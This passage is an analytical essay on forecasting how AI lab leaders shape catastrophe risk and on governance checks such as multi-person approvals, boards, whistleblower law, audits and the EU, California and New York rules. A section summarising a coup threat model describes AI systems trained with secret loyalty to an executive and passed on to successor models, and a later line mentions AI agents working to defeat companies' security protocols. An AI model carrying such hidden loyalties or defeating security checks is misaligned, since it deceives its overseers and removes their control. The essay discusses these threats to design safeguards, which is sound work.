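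A forecast conditional on a change of leader does not measure the effect of that change. The blogger Dynomight illustrates the problem with vitamin D in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high vitamin D levels die less often, but they are also richer and thinner and exercise more, so taking a pill may do very little. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives a political example, in which Hillary Clinton's election and a nuclear attack on America are both more likely if Kim Jong-Un is still in power. A market would then give a higher probability of an attack if Clinton were elected, even if she had no effect on it.

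The same illusion could easily arise at AI labs, because a frightening accident might lead boards to appoint careful people. In the following example, there is a 30% chance of an accident, and the careful leader is safer whether or not it happens.

| | Chance that a careful leader gets the job | Risk under a careful leader | Risk under another leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident (30%) | 80% | 40% | 50% |
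| No accident (70%) | 20% | 10% | 15% |

The risk is 29% given a careful leader and 18% given another leader. Careful leaders look more dangerous because they mostly get the job when things have already gone wrong. Putting a careful leader in charge regardless of accidents would lower the risk from 25.5% to 19%.

*Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later*, from FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasts made by AI, lists conditions under which a conditional forecast does show cause and effect. The person deciding must fully control the decision, the forecaster must know the background, and the decision must be made soon and be hard to reverse. A board meets these conditions only in part, because it can keep a chief executive in March and dismiss him in April, and it knows things that outside forecasters don't.

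A question that names a decision and a near date avoids most of the problem, because little else can change in the meantime. For example, a forecaster could ask:

- If the board of lab X decides on March 1 to keep its chief executive, will outside evaluators have at least four weeks with its next frontier model before release?
- If the board decides on March 1 to appoint its head of research as chief executive, will outside evaluators have at least four weeks with that model before release?

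The two questions differ only in the decision. The same forecaster should answer both in one sitting, so that a change of mood isn't mistaken for an effect of the leader. Both questions include the replacement's name, because the effect of the executive depends on who would take over. The outcome is an action by a lab that anyone can check within about a year. The four-week threshold should be long enough to leave the answer in doubt. McCaslin and colleagues also adjusted their thresholds to keep the answers in doubt, and found that experts tended to suggest dramatic events that were unlikely to happen.

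The forecaster then combines these answers with a second forecast, of how much the testing affects the risk of catastrophe. If appointing the head of research would raise the chance of four weeks' testing from 40% to 60%, and catastrophe is 22% likely with the testing and 26% likely without it, her appointment lowers the risk by 0.2 × 4, or 0.8 percentage points. People who disagree about her can see whether they disagree about what she would do or about whether the testing would help. The next release will settle the disagreement about what she would do.

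People rarely bet much on such questions. FutureSearch's *Fire the CEO* points out that a market conditional on an unlikely dismissal will almost always be cancelled, so traders have little reason to take part. An AI system can make the forecast without that incentive. FutureSearch asked its own system what would happen to earnings three years later if the boards of eight large companies replaced their chief executives, and it forecast slightly lower earnings in every case. Tesla's gap was close to zero, and the others were between 5% and 12% of the range the system gave as likely. A second run gave similar gaps, which shows that the system is consistent but not that it is right.

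Small changes in the question changed the forecasts a lot. Dismissing Musk from Tesla hardly affected forecast earnings but cut the forecast share price by a quarter. Some replacements raised a company's forecast value in the earlier exercise, where the board appointed a named and willing successor within weeks. None did in the later exercise, where the board dismissed the executive before searching for a successor. Meta was only in the earlier exercise, because Zuckerberg has enough votes to prevent any board from dismissing him. The system's forecasts assumed that he would keep those votes after being replaced, so no successor could cut AI spending without his consent. A question about replacing Zuckerberg should therefore specify whether he keeps his shares.

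Questions about what leaders say are harder to settle. In June, Metaculus showed a 10% chance that the chief executive of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet would pledge limits on AI autonomy before 2027. In November, Altman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people's abilities. People could argue at length about whether his proposal is a pledge and whether it concerns autonomy, and we would learn little from the answer about how OpenAI trains its next model.

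### Judging beliefs by costly acts

A forecaster who doesn't know whether a leader is careful or reckless can update on what the leader does. An action is strong evidence if one kind of leader would be much more likely to take it than the other. Few executives will delay a finished model while a competitor takes their customers, so a delay like that is better evidence of care than a speech about safety, which almost any executive will give.

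| Evidence | Chance if careful | Chance if ordinary | Chance if reckless | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speech about safety | 90% | 80% | 70% | 23.6% |
| A costly delay for safety testing | 60% | 30% | 10% | 21.9% |

The new forecast starts with each leader's original chance of 0.4, 0.4 or 0.2, multiplied by the figure in the table and rescaled so that the results add up to 1. After the delay, the chance that the leader is careful rises from 40% to 63%, and the chance that the leader is reckless falls from 20% to 5%. Weighting the shrunken risks by the new chances gives a forecast of 21.9%. The speech lowers the forecast by less than half a percentage point.

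A delay is weaker evidence of caution if the model was not ready, since a reckless leader would have delayed it too. Letting outside evaluators publish their findings without the company's approval would be better evidence, since an executive gains little from it if the findings are bad. Overruling the company's own safety staff to meet a launch date is strong evidence of recklessness. Outsiders usually hear about launches but seldom hear that staff were overruled, so a forecaster should not treat a lack of reports as proof that it didn't happen.

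### After a leadership change

When a leader leaves, the successor usually comes from inside the company and has often spent years helping to carry out the old leader's plans. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Global CEO Turnover Index* reports that 88% of the chief executives who took over S&P 500 companies in the first half of 2026 were internal appointments. A leader's departure is therefore not enough reason to go back to the average of 24%.

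Suppose a successor has a 60% chance of being the same kind of leader as the predecessor, and is otherwise a random draw from the original mixture, which has an average risk of 24%. If a reckless leader with a risk of 31.8% leaves, the forecast should fall to 0.6 × 31.8% + 0.4 × 24%, or 28.7%. The departure removes about 40% of the reckless leader's extra risk above the average. Once the board names the successor, the forecaster can replace the 60% with evidence about that person.

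A forecaster can learn little about the successor from their first few months, because the next model may already be in training and the old leader may have signed the contracts for its computing power. The forecaster also should not credit the successor with changes that the board already wanted.

Leaders can also change their minds without leaving, as Hassabis did about how soon AGI would arrive. If a leader each year has a 12% chance of leaving and a 10% chance of changing their mind on the relevant question, the chance that they are still in charge and hold the same belief after three years is (0.88 × 0.9)³, or about 50%. A 2023 profile of an executive should therefore count for much less than what they have done this year.

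### Counting one person's influence once

A forecaster can easily count the same leader twice. Someone who raises an expert estimate of AI risk because a lab's leader is reckless may be adding a danger the experts had already included. The forecaster can avoid this by setting the risk higher for some leaders and lower for others while keeping the average at 24%, provided that the 24% did not assume a particular leader.

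The same mistake can occur further down the chain. Suppose a reckless leader doubles the odds of catastrophe entirely by cutting tests. A forecaster who starts at 24% and doubles the odds once for the leader and again for the poor testing gets 56%, when the right answer is 39%. To avoid counting the same effect twice, the forecaster should use the leader's recklessness to predict the testing until the test record is known, then use the record and consider only the leader's other effects on the risk.

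Turnover should also be counted only once. The mixture weights in the example (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2) describe who will run the decisive lab when it matters, so they already allow for departures. A forecaster needs to add turnover only when starting from the people now in charge instead of from the mixture.

Musk's influence is especially hard to model because SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Google. A forecast that treats him only as the head of SpaceX omits part of his influence, but adding a separate Musk effect to every lab's risk may count the same decision about data centres three times.

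### Vivid stories and hindsight

Executives' lives make good stories, so forecasters can give them too much weight. In June 2026, Jordi Visser of 22V Research said on a podcast that he would be "shocked" if Altman was still running OpenAI in a year (Liverance, 2026, *I'd Be Shocked If Within a Year Sam Altman Is Still Running*). Taken literally, this implies perhaps a 90% chance that Altman leaves within the year. Betting markets implied a little under 30% for a full year, and the average for CEOs of large companies is about 12%. Visser may have had good reasons, but a forecaster should start from the 12% and ask what evidence about Altman could justify a much higher number.

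Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less likely. "Altman leaves after a quarrel with his board about safety" may sound more plausible than "Altman leaves", but it can't be more probable, because the first can't happen without the second. A forecaster can test a forecast by removing the leader's name and biography, leaving only the company's decisions, votes and finances, and redoing the estimate. If the estimate changes a lot, the forecaster should be able to say which fact about the person caused the change.

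Hindsight causes the opposite problem, since people judge a leader by how things turned out. A decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the labs were in good hands, though many people will conclude that they were. In the example, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 80% under the careful leader and 68% under the reckless one, so a good outcome should lower the odds that the leader was reckless rather than careful by only about 15%. Forecasters will learn much more from smaller predictions, such as how long a lab will test its next model, if they write down the number and their reason for it before the lab announces a date.

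## Governance rules that hold whoever is in charge

A forecaster who doesn't know who will run the decisive lab can spread the probability over several kinds of leader, but people who write laws and company charters have to choose one set of rules, which will apply to leaders nobody has appointed yet. Rules designed around Amodei's conscience or Musk's temper could soon apply to somebody quite different. At the departure rates in the forecasting example, there is only about a one-in-five chance that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX will all still be in their jobs in three years.

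### Lower risk and less dependence

A rule can make a catastrophe less likely on average without making the risk depend less on who is in charge, and vice versa. The table uses the three kinds of leader from the forecasting example, with the same chances of heading the decisive lab (40%, 40% and 20%). The rules and their effects are invented. The last column is the square root of the between-leader variance.

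| Rule | Careful | Ordinary | Reckless | Average risk | Effect of a typical leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 10% | 25% | 50% | 24% | 15 points |
| Better protection against theft of the model | 5% | 20% | 45% | 19% | 15 points |
| A committee that pulls every leader halfway to the average | 17% | 24.5% | 37% | 24% | 7 points |
| A committee that can veto dangerous steps | 10% | 22% | 30% | 19% | 8 points |
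| Investors make the main decisions | 25% | 25% | 30% | 26% | 2 points |

Better security helps under every leader, but the choice of leader matters as much as before. The halfway committee restrains the reckless leader and speeds up the careful one, so average risk stays the same. If investors make the decisions, the choice of chief executive hardly matters, but average risk rises.

Average risk matters most, because it measures how likely the catastrophe is. Making risk depend less on who is in charge is still useful, because it protects against misjudging who that will be. Suppose the estimated chances of a careful and a reckless leader were backwards, and the true chances are 20% and 40%. Without a new rule, the average risk rises from 24% to 32%. With investors in charge, it rises only from 26% to 27%, so that rule is now better than no new rule instead of worse. The veto still does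 best, at 23%.

### Checks that bind a careful leader

Checks on leaders' power also constrain leaders who want to be careful. Staff, investors and the Pentagon have mostly used their power over the labs to oppose restraint, and a new committee might do the same. Its members might also know less than the chief executive, or have more money at stake.

Concentrated power produces good results as well as bad ones. In 2005 Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira found that share returns varied more at large American companies whose chief executives had more power. A company that divides power may therefore give up some of its best years to avoid some of its worst. That trade is worth making when the worst outcome is human extinction, provided that the people who share power do not want to move faster than the leader.

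A one-sided rule answers much of this objection. Several people must agree before the lab takes a dangerous step, but any one of them can hold it up. A careful chief executive can then still stop the lab, and a foolish committee can do little harm beyond causing delay. It is also safer to let a board block particular steps, such as a release, than to let it dismiss the chief executive. Blocking a release can't make the lab more reckless, but a new chief executive might be worse than the old one.

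Rules that let someone veto a step fail when waiting is dangerous, such as when a lab needs to replace a flawed model that millions of people are using. The person with the veto can also trade it for a promotion or a bigger budget. Few steps should therefore need approval, and switching a model off should never be one of them.

### Several approvals for dangerous steps

American rules require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. To launch a land-based missile, two officers must turn their keys together. Nobody is known to have launched an American nuclear weapon without authority, though technical locks probably also helped prevent it.

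A lab could require more than one person's approval before anyone copies a model's weights, removes its safeguards or lets it train its successor. Engineers can enforce the rule in software by splitting a cryptographic key among five people so that it works only if at least three of them use their parts.

The benefit of requiring two people to approve a risky step depends on how independently they judge. Suppose a chief executive and a second approver would each wrongly approve a dangerous step 30% of the time. If they judge independently, both approve it 9% of the time. If the second approver copies the chief executive half the time and judges independently otherwise, both approve it 19.5% of the time. Requiring both approvals also blocks more safe steps. If each approver would independently block a safe step 10% of the time, the rule blocks 19% of safe steps.

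People also stop checking when nothing ever goes wrong. In August 2007 an American bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that crews had loaded by mistake. Several people were supposed to check the missiles, but nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

The nuclear rule has a larger gap at the top, because an American president can order a launch alone and the officers check only that the order is genuine. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. A chief executive could get around a similar rule at a lab by appointing friends as keyholders or telling engineers to build a copy of the model without the lock. To prevent this, someone other than the chief executive must choose the keyholders, and an outside body must hear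 about any change to the lock.

### Boards, votes and successors

A board can restrain a chief executive only if it knows what is happening and has the power to act. The blood-testing company Theranos had two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, on its board. When Shultz's grandson, who worked there, told him the tests were unreliable, Shultz believed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, instead. Holmes also controlled about 99% of the shareholder votes, so the directors could have done little against her even if they had believed the grandson.

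Directors of a lab could get independent information from a safety officer whom only they can dismiss, and from incident logs that reach them without passing through management. There is some evidence from banks that such officers help. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found in 2013 that American banks with stronger and more independent risk officers before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans once it began. Cautious banks may also be more likely to hire strong risk officers, so the officers may not explain the whole difference. An executive can get around these rules by sending the directors more documents than they can read, or by moving dangerous work to a project that the logs don't cover.

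A founder with enough votes can replace the directors. The usual remedy is to set a date on which super-voting shares become ordinary ones. Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, reported in 2018 that seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent super-voting shares were worth less than companies whose shares had such a date. He compared their value to investors, not their safety. Seven years is also too long for AI, because a limit of that length starting today would leave Musk in control of SpaceX until late 2033, after the date when Metaculus forecasters expected AGI.

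Founders also look for ways to keep control. In 2016 Facebook planned to issue nonvoting shares, which would have let Zuckerberg sell much of his stake and keep majority control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify. But limits on founders' votes are a doubtful safety measure, because they make leaders depend more on investors. Zuckerberg would be able to stop training for a year only because nobody can dismiss him. A better rule would leave founders their votes on ordinary business but require separate approval for a few steps, such as publishing the weights of a frontier model.

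Succession plans require fewer resources and are less controversial. When the chief executive of McDonald's died suddenly in April 2004, the board named his successor within hours. When the successor fell ill and resigned that November, the board again had a replacement ready. OpenAI's board, by contrast, went through two interim chief executives in three days in 2023. A lab's plan should also determine who takes over the leader's access to the lab's models, because a dismissed executive who can still use them could do serious damage. A chief executive can undermine any such plan by driving out every potential successor.

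### Staff who report and outsiders who test

Employees see things that directors and regulators don't. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can often collect part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

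The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, offers no such reward, but it gives some employees strong protection. If an employee shows that making a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must normally share these reports with directors and senior officers every quarter, but need not share a report with an executive accused in it.

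An executive could exploit gaps in this protection. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a reorganisation could leave very few people covered. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal acts. The special protection also applies only to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, the organisation at the centre of Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI.

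Evaluators have a different weakness because they may depend on the company they evaluate. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a common fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

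American law does not yet go that far for AI. A California act of 2026, SB 813, lets the state certify independent auditors, but labs do not have to use them (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). New York's legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits from their bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They did make large developers fund the new regulatory office through shared assessments. As in Gujarat, the people doing the checking will not depend on any one company for their pay.

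Finding evaluators with no ties to a lab is difficult too. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed advice on how California should check what labs tell it. One of the paper's co-writers has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, has moved to OpenAI.

Even an independent evaluator sees only what the lab provides. An executive can hand over a model only three days before its launch, or withhold a stronger one that the company uses internally. Evaluators therefore need permanent access to the models running inside the company as well as those it plans to sell.

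### Fitness tests for senior managers

In Britain, banks need regulators' approval to appoint a chief executive, and regulators can punish that person individually. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter, but let him keep his job. Similar rules could matter at AI labs, where the company usually pays any fines.

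Regulators can also approve the wrong person. In 2010 they accepted Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chairman of the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the bank revealed a £1.5 billion shortfall. Britain then tightened its rules, but regulators can still assess a candidate's honesty and competence more easily than their judgement about risks nobody has faced before.

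A fitness test for lab leaders could reasonably check whether they had lied to their boards or punished people for reporting dangers. It should not test their opinions about AI, because executives would learn the approved answers and a government could use the test to remove anyone who refused its demands. The Pentagon might well have failed Amodei for refusing its terms. An executive could also escape the test by giving the title to a colleague who would pass and continuing to make the decisions. British regulators try to prevent this by making banks record who is responsible for what.

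### When the leader wants power

A leader who wants to seize power will treat every check as an obstacle. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that one person could use AI to take over even an established democracy. Rulers have always needed soldiers who would fight for them and officials who would carry out their orders. Machines could remove that need in three ways:

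- Open loyalty. A leader replaces soldiers, officials or engineers with AI systems that obey only him.
- Secret loyalty. A chief executive has his AI workforce train the next model to serve him while appearing to serve everyone. That model passes the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually the army buys one.
- Exclusive access. A few people keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves.

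A secret loyalty is harder to hide when more engineers must help insert it. Suppose, for illustration, that each engineer has a 5% chance of exposing the plan. If it takes 50 engineers, the chance that nobody talks is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If it takes five, the chance is 77%. If AI does all the work, no engineer is in a position to expose the plan. The real chances of secrecy would be higher because a plotter would pick people he trusted, but this makes a large workforce a weaker safeguard without making a small one any stronger.

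Forethought recommends security measures that guard against even a lab's own executives. Several people should have to approve any use of a model without safeguards, and separate human teams should control different stages of training even after AI could do all the work. Staff should store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places to detect tampering. Models should refuse to help insert secret loyalties, and could alert outsiders when anyone asks for help with a coup. Auditors should see the training data and code as well as the model.

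Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but says that some, such as terms in a government contract, can't be changed without another party's consent. It also thinks many people would seize power only if it were easy, so even protections that a leader could remove would stop most attempts. This is plausible but untested, because nobody has yet had such an opportunity with AI. If it is true, a lab must introduce the protections before AI replaces most of its engineers, because by then the staff who would insist on keeping them will be gone.

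Writing later from inside OpenAI, Dean Ball calls concentration of power the largest long-run risk from AI (Ball 2026, *Introducing Intelligence Age*). He argues that written rules, which James Madison called "parchment barriers", cannot restrain the powerful by themselves, and he wants several centres of power that can check one another. He also argues that people could lose their say in government even while elections continue, because a state with robot police and revenue from data centres would no longer need their cooperation. If he is right, preventing coups would not be enough to protect people's say in government.

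OpenAI, Ball's employer, would presumably be one of those centres of power, so it has an interest in his conclusion. But he and Forethought agree on the main point. They want to prevent any single group from becoming much stronger than everyone else, without putting every dangerous ability in public hands. However, competition between labs, which helps to prevent a seizure of power, also makes it harder for any of them to slow down.

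### What current law reaches

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply no matter who runs a lab. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, gives the details of New York's act.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
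| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Can the regulator demand access to a model? | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European Commission has by far the strongest powers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company that refuses access can face the same maximum fine as one that breaks the main rules. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so its maximum fine would have been about $6 billion, less than half of what it paid for its stake in Scale AI. A determined founder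 could afford that, but would find it harder to ignore an order to withdraw a model from the European market.

The Commission may struggle to use these powers. Christoph reports that the unit supervising the riskiest models is small, and cites a recommendation to expand such supervision to at least 160 staff by 2030. The Act also exempts military uses, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. A lab that kept its best model for its own research could therefore avoid much of the scrutiny.

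SB 53 covers models that developers use internally. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state government summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from these models. But each company writes its own framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A chief executive can therefore legally drop a promise from the framework. Breaking a promise that is still in it risks a fine, but Meta earns the amount of that fine in under three minutes.

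Neither state's law adequately covers a seizure of power. Both define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, so a bloodless coup might not qualify. These kinds include a model escaping its developer's control, but a model secretly loyal to the chief executive might not count, because it would be doing what the head of the company wanted. Both laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government.

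New York at least requires a privately held developer to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or has in the past five years. Information about voting power would be more useful than ownership for judging who is in control. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California may go further. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to prepare recommendations, and *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the proposals included placing independent verifiers inside labs and requiring an emergency shut-off. The verifiers would see internal models for themselves, while SB 53 relies on the company to describe them. The state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards on November 18, but labs do not yet have to accept verifiers.

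Britain has so far only proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage the risks, and the public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands. The proposal has no penalties so far. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that dedicated British legislation will have to wait for the international talks.

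Burnham discussed the dangers with Amodei and Hassabis before announcing the plan, and intended to speak to Altman. Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind day to day. A compact that assigned duties to whoever holds a particular post would not depend on a prime minister knowing which executives to contact.

### Would state control help?

A government could also take over the labs, replacing the executives with officials who answer to courts, a legislature and voters. American presidents must leave after two terms, while Zuckerberg has run Meta for 22 years. Jones and Olken's results suggest that democratic institutions limit one person's influence.

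But a national AI project would put the only frontier lab under one president. Forethought argues that this would make a coup more likely, because no rival would have the skill to find a secret loyalty in the project's models and the army would depend on a single supplier. A project without competitors would also have less reason to share its best systems. On the other hand, a national project could end the race between American labs and protect the weights better, which could reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

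Regulation depends on politicians too. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that Newsom vetoed a bill with a shut-off requirement in 2024, then revived the idea two years later. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) mentions AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. He leaves office in January 2027, and his successor can cancel the order. Congress could also override state laws, and a bipartisan draft from June would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

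Transferring control to the state therefore moves much of the dependence from executives to politicians, and reduces it only if several public bodies can inspect the project and stop it. For any centralised project, Forethought recommends oversight by legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments, with no official able to decide too much alone. Governments are most likely to take over the labs in an emergency, which is also when they are most likely to drop these safeguards.
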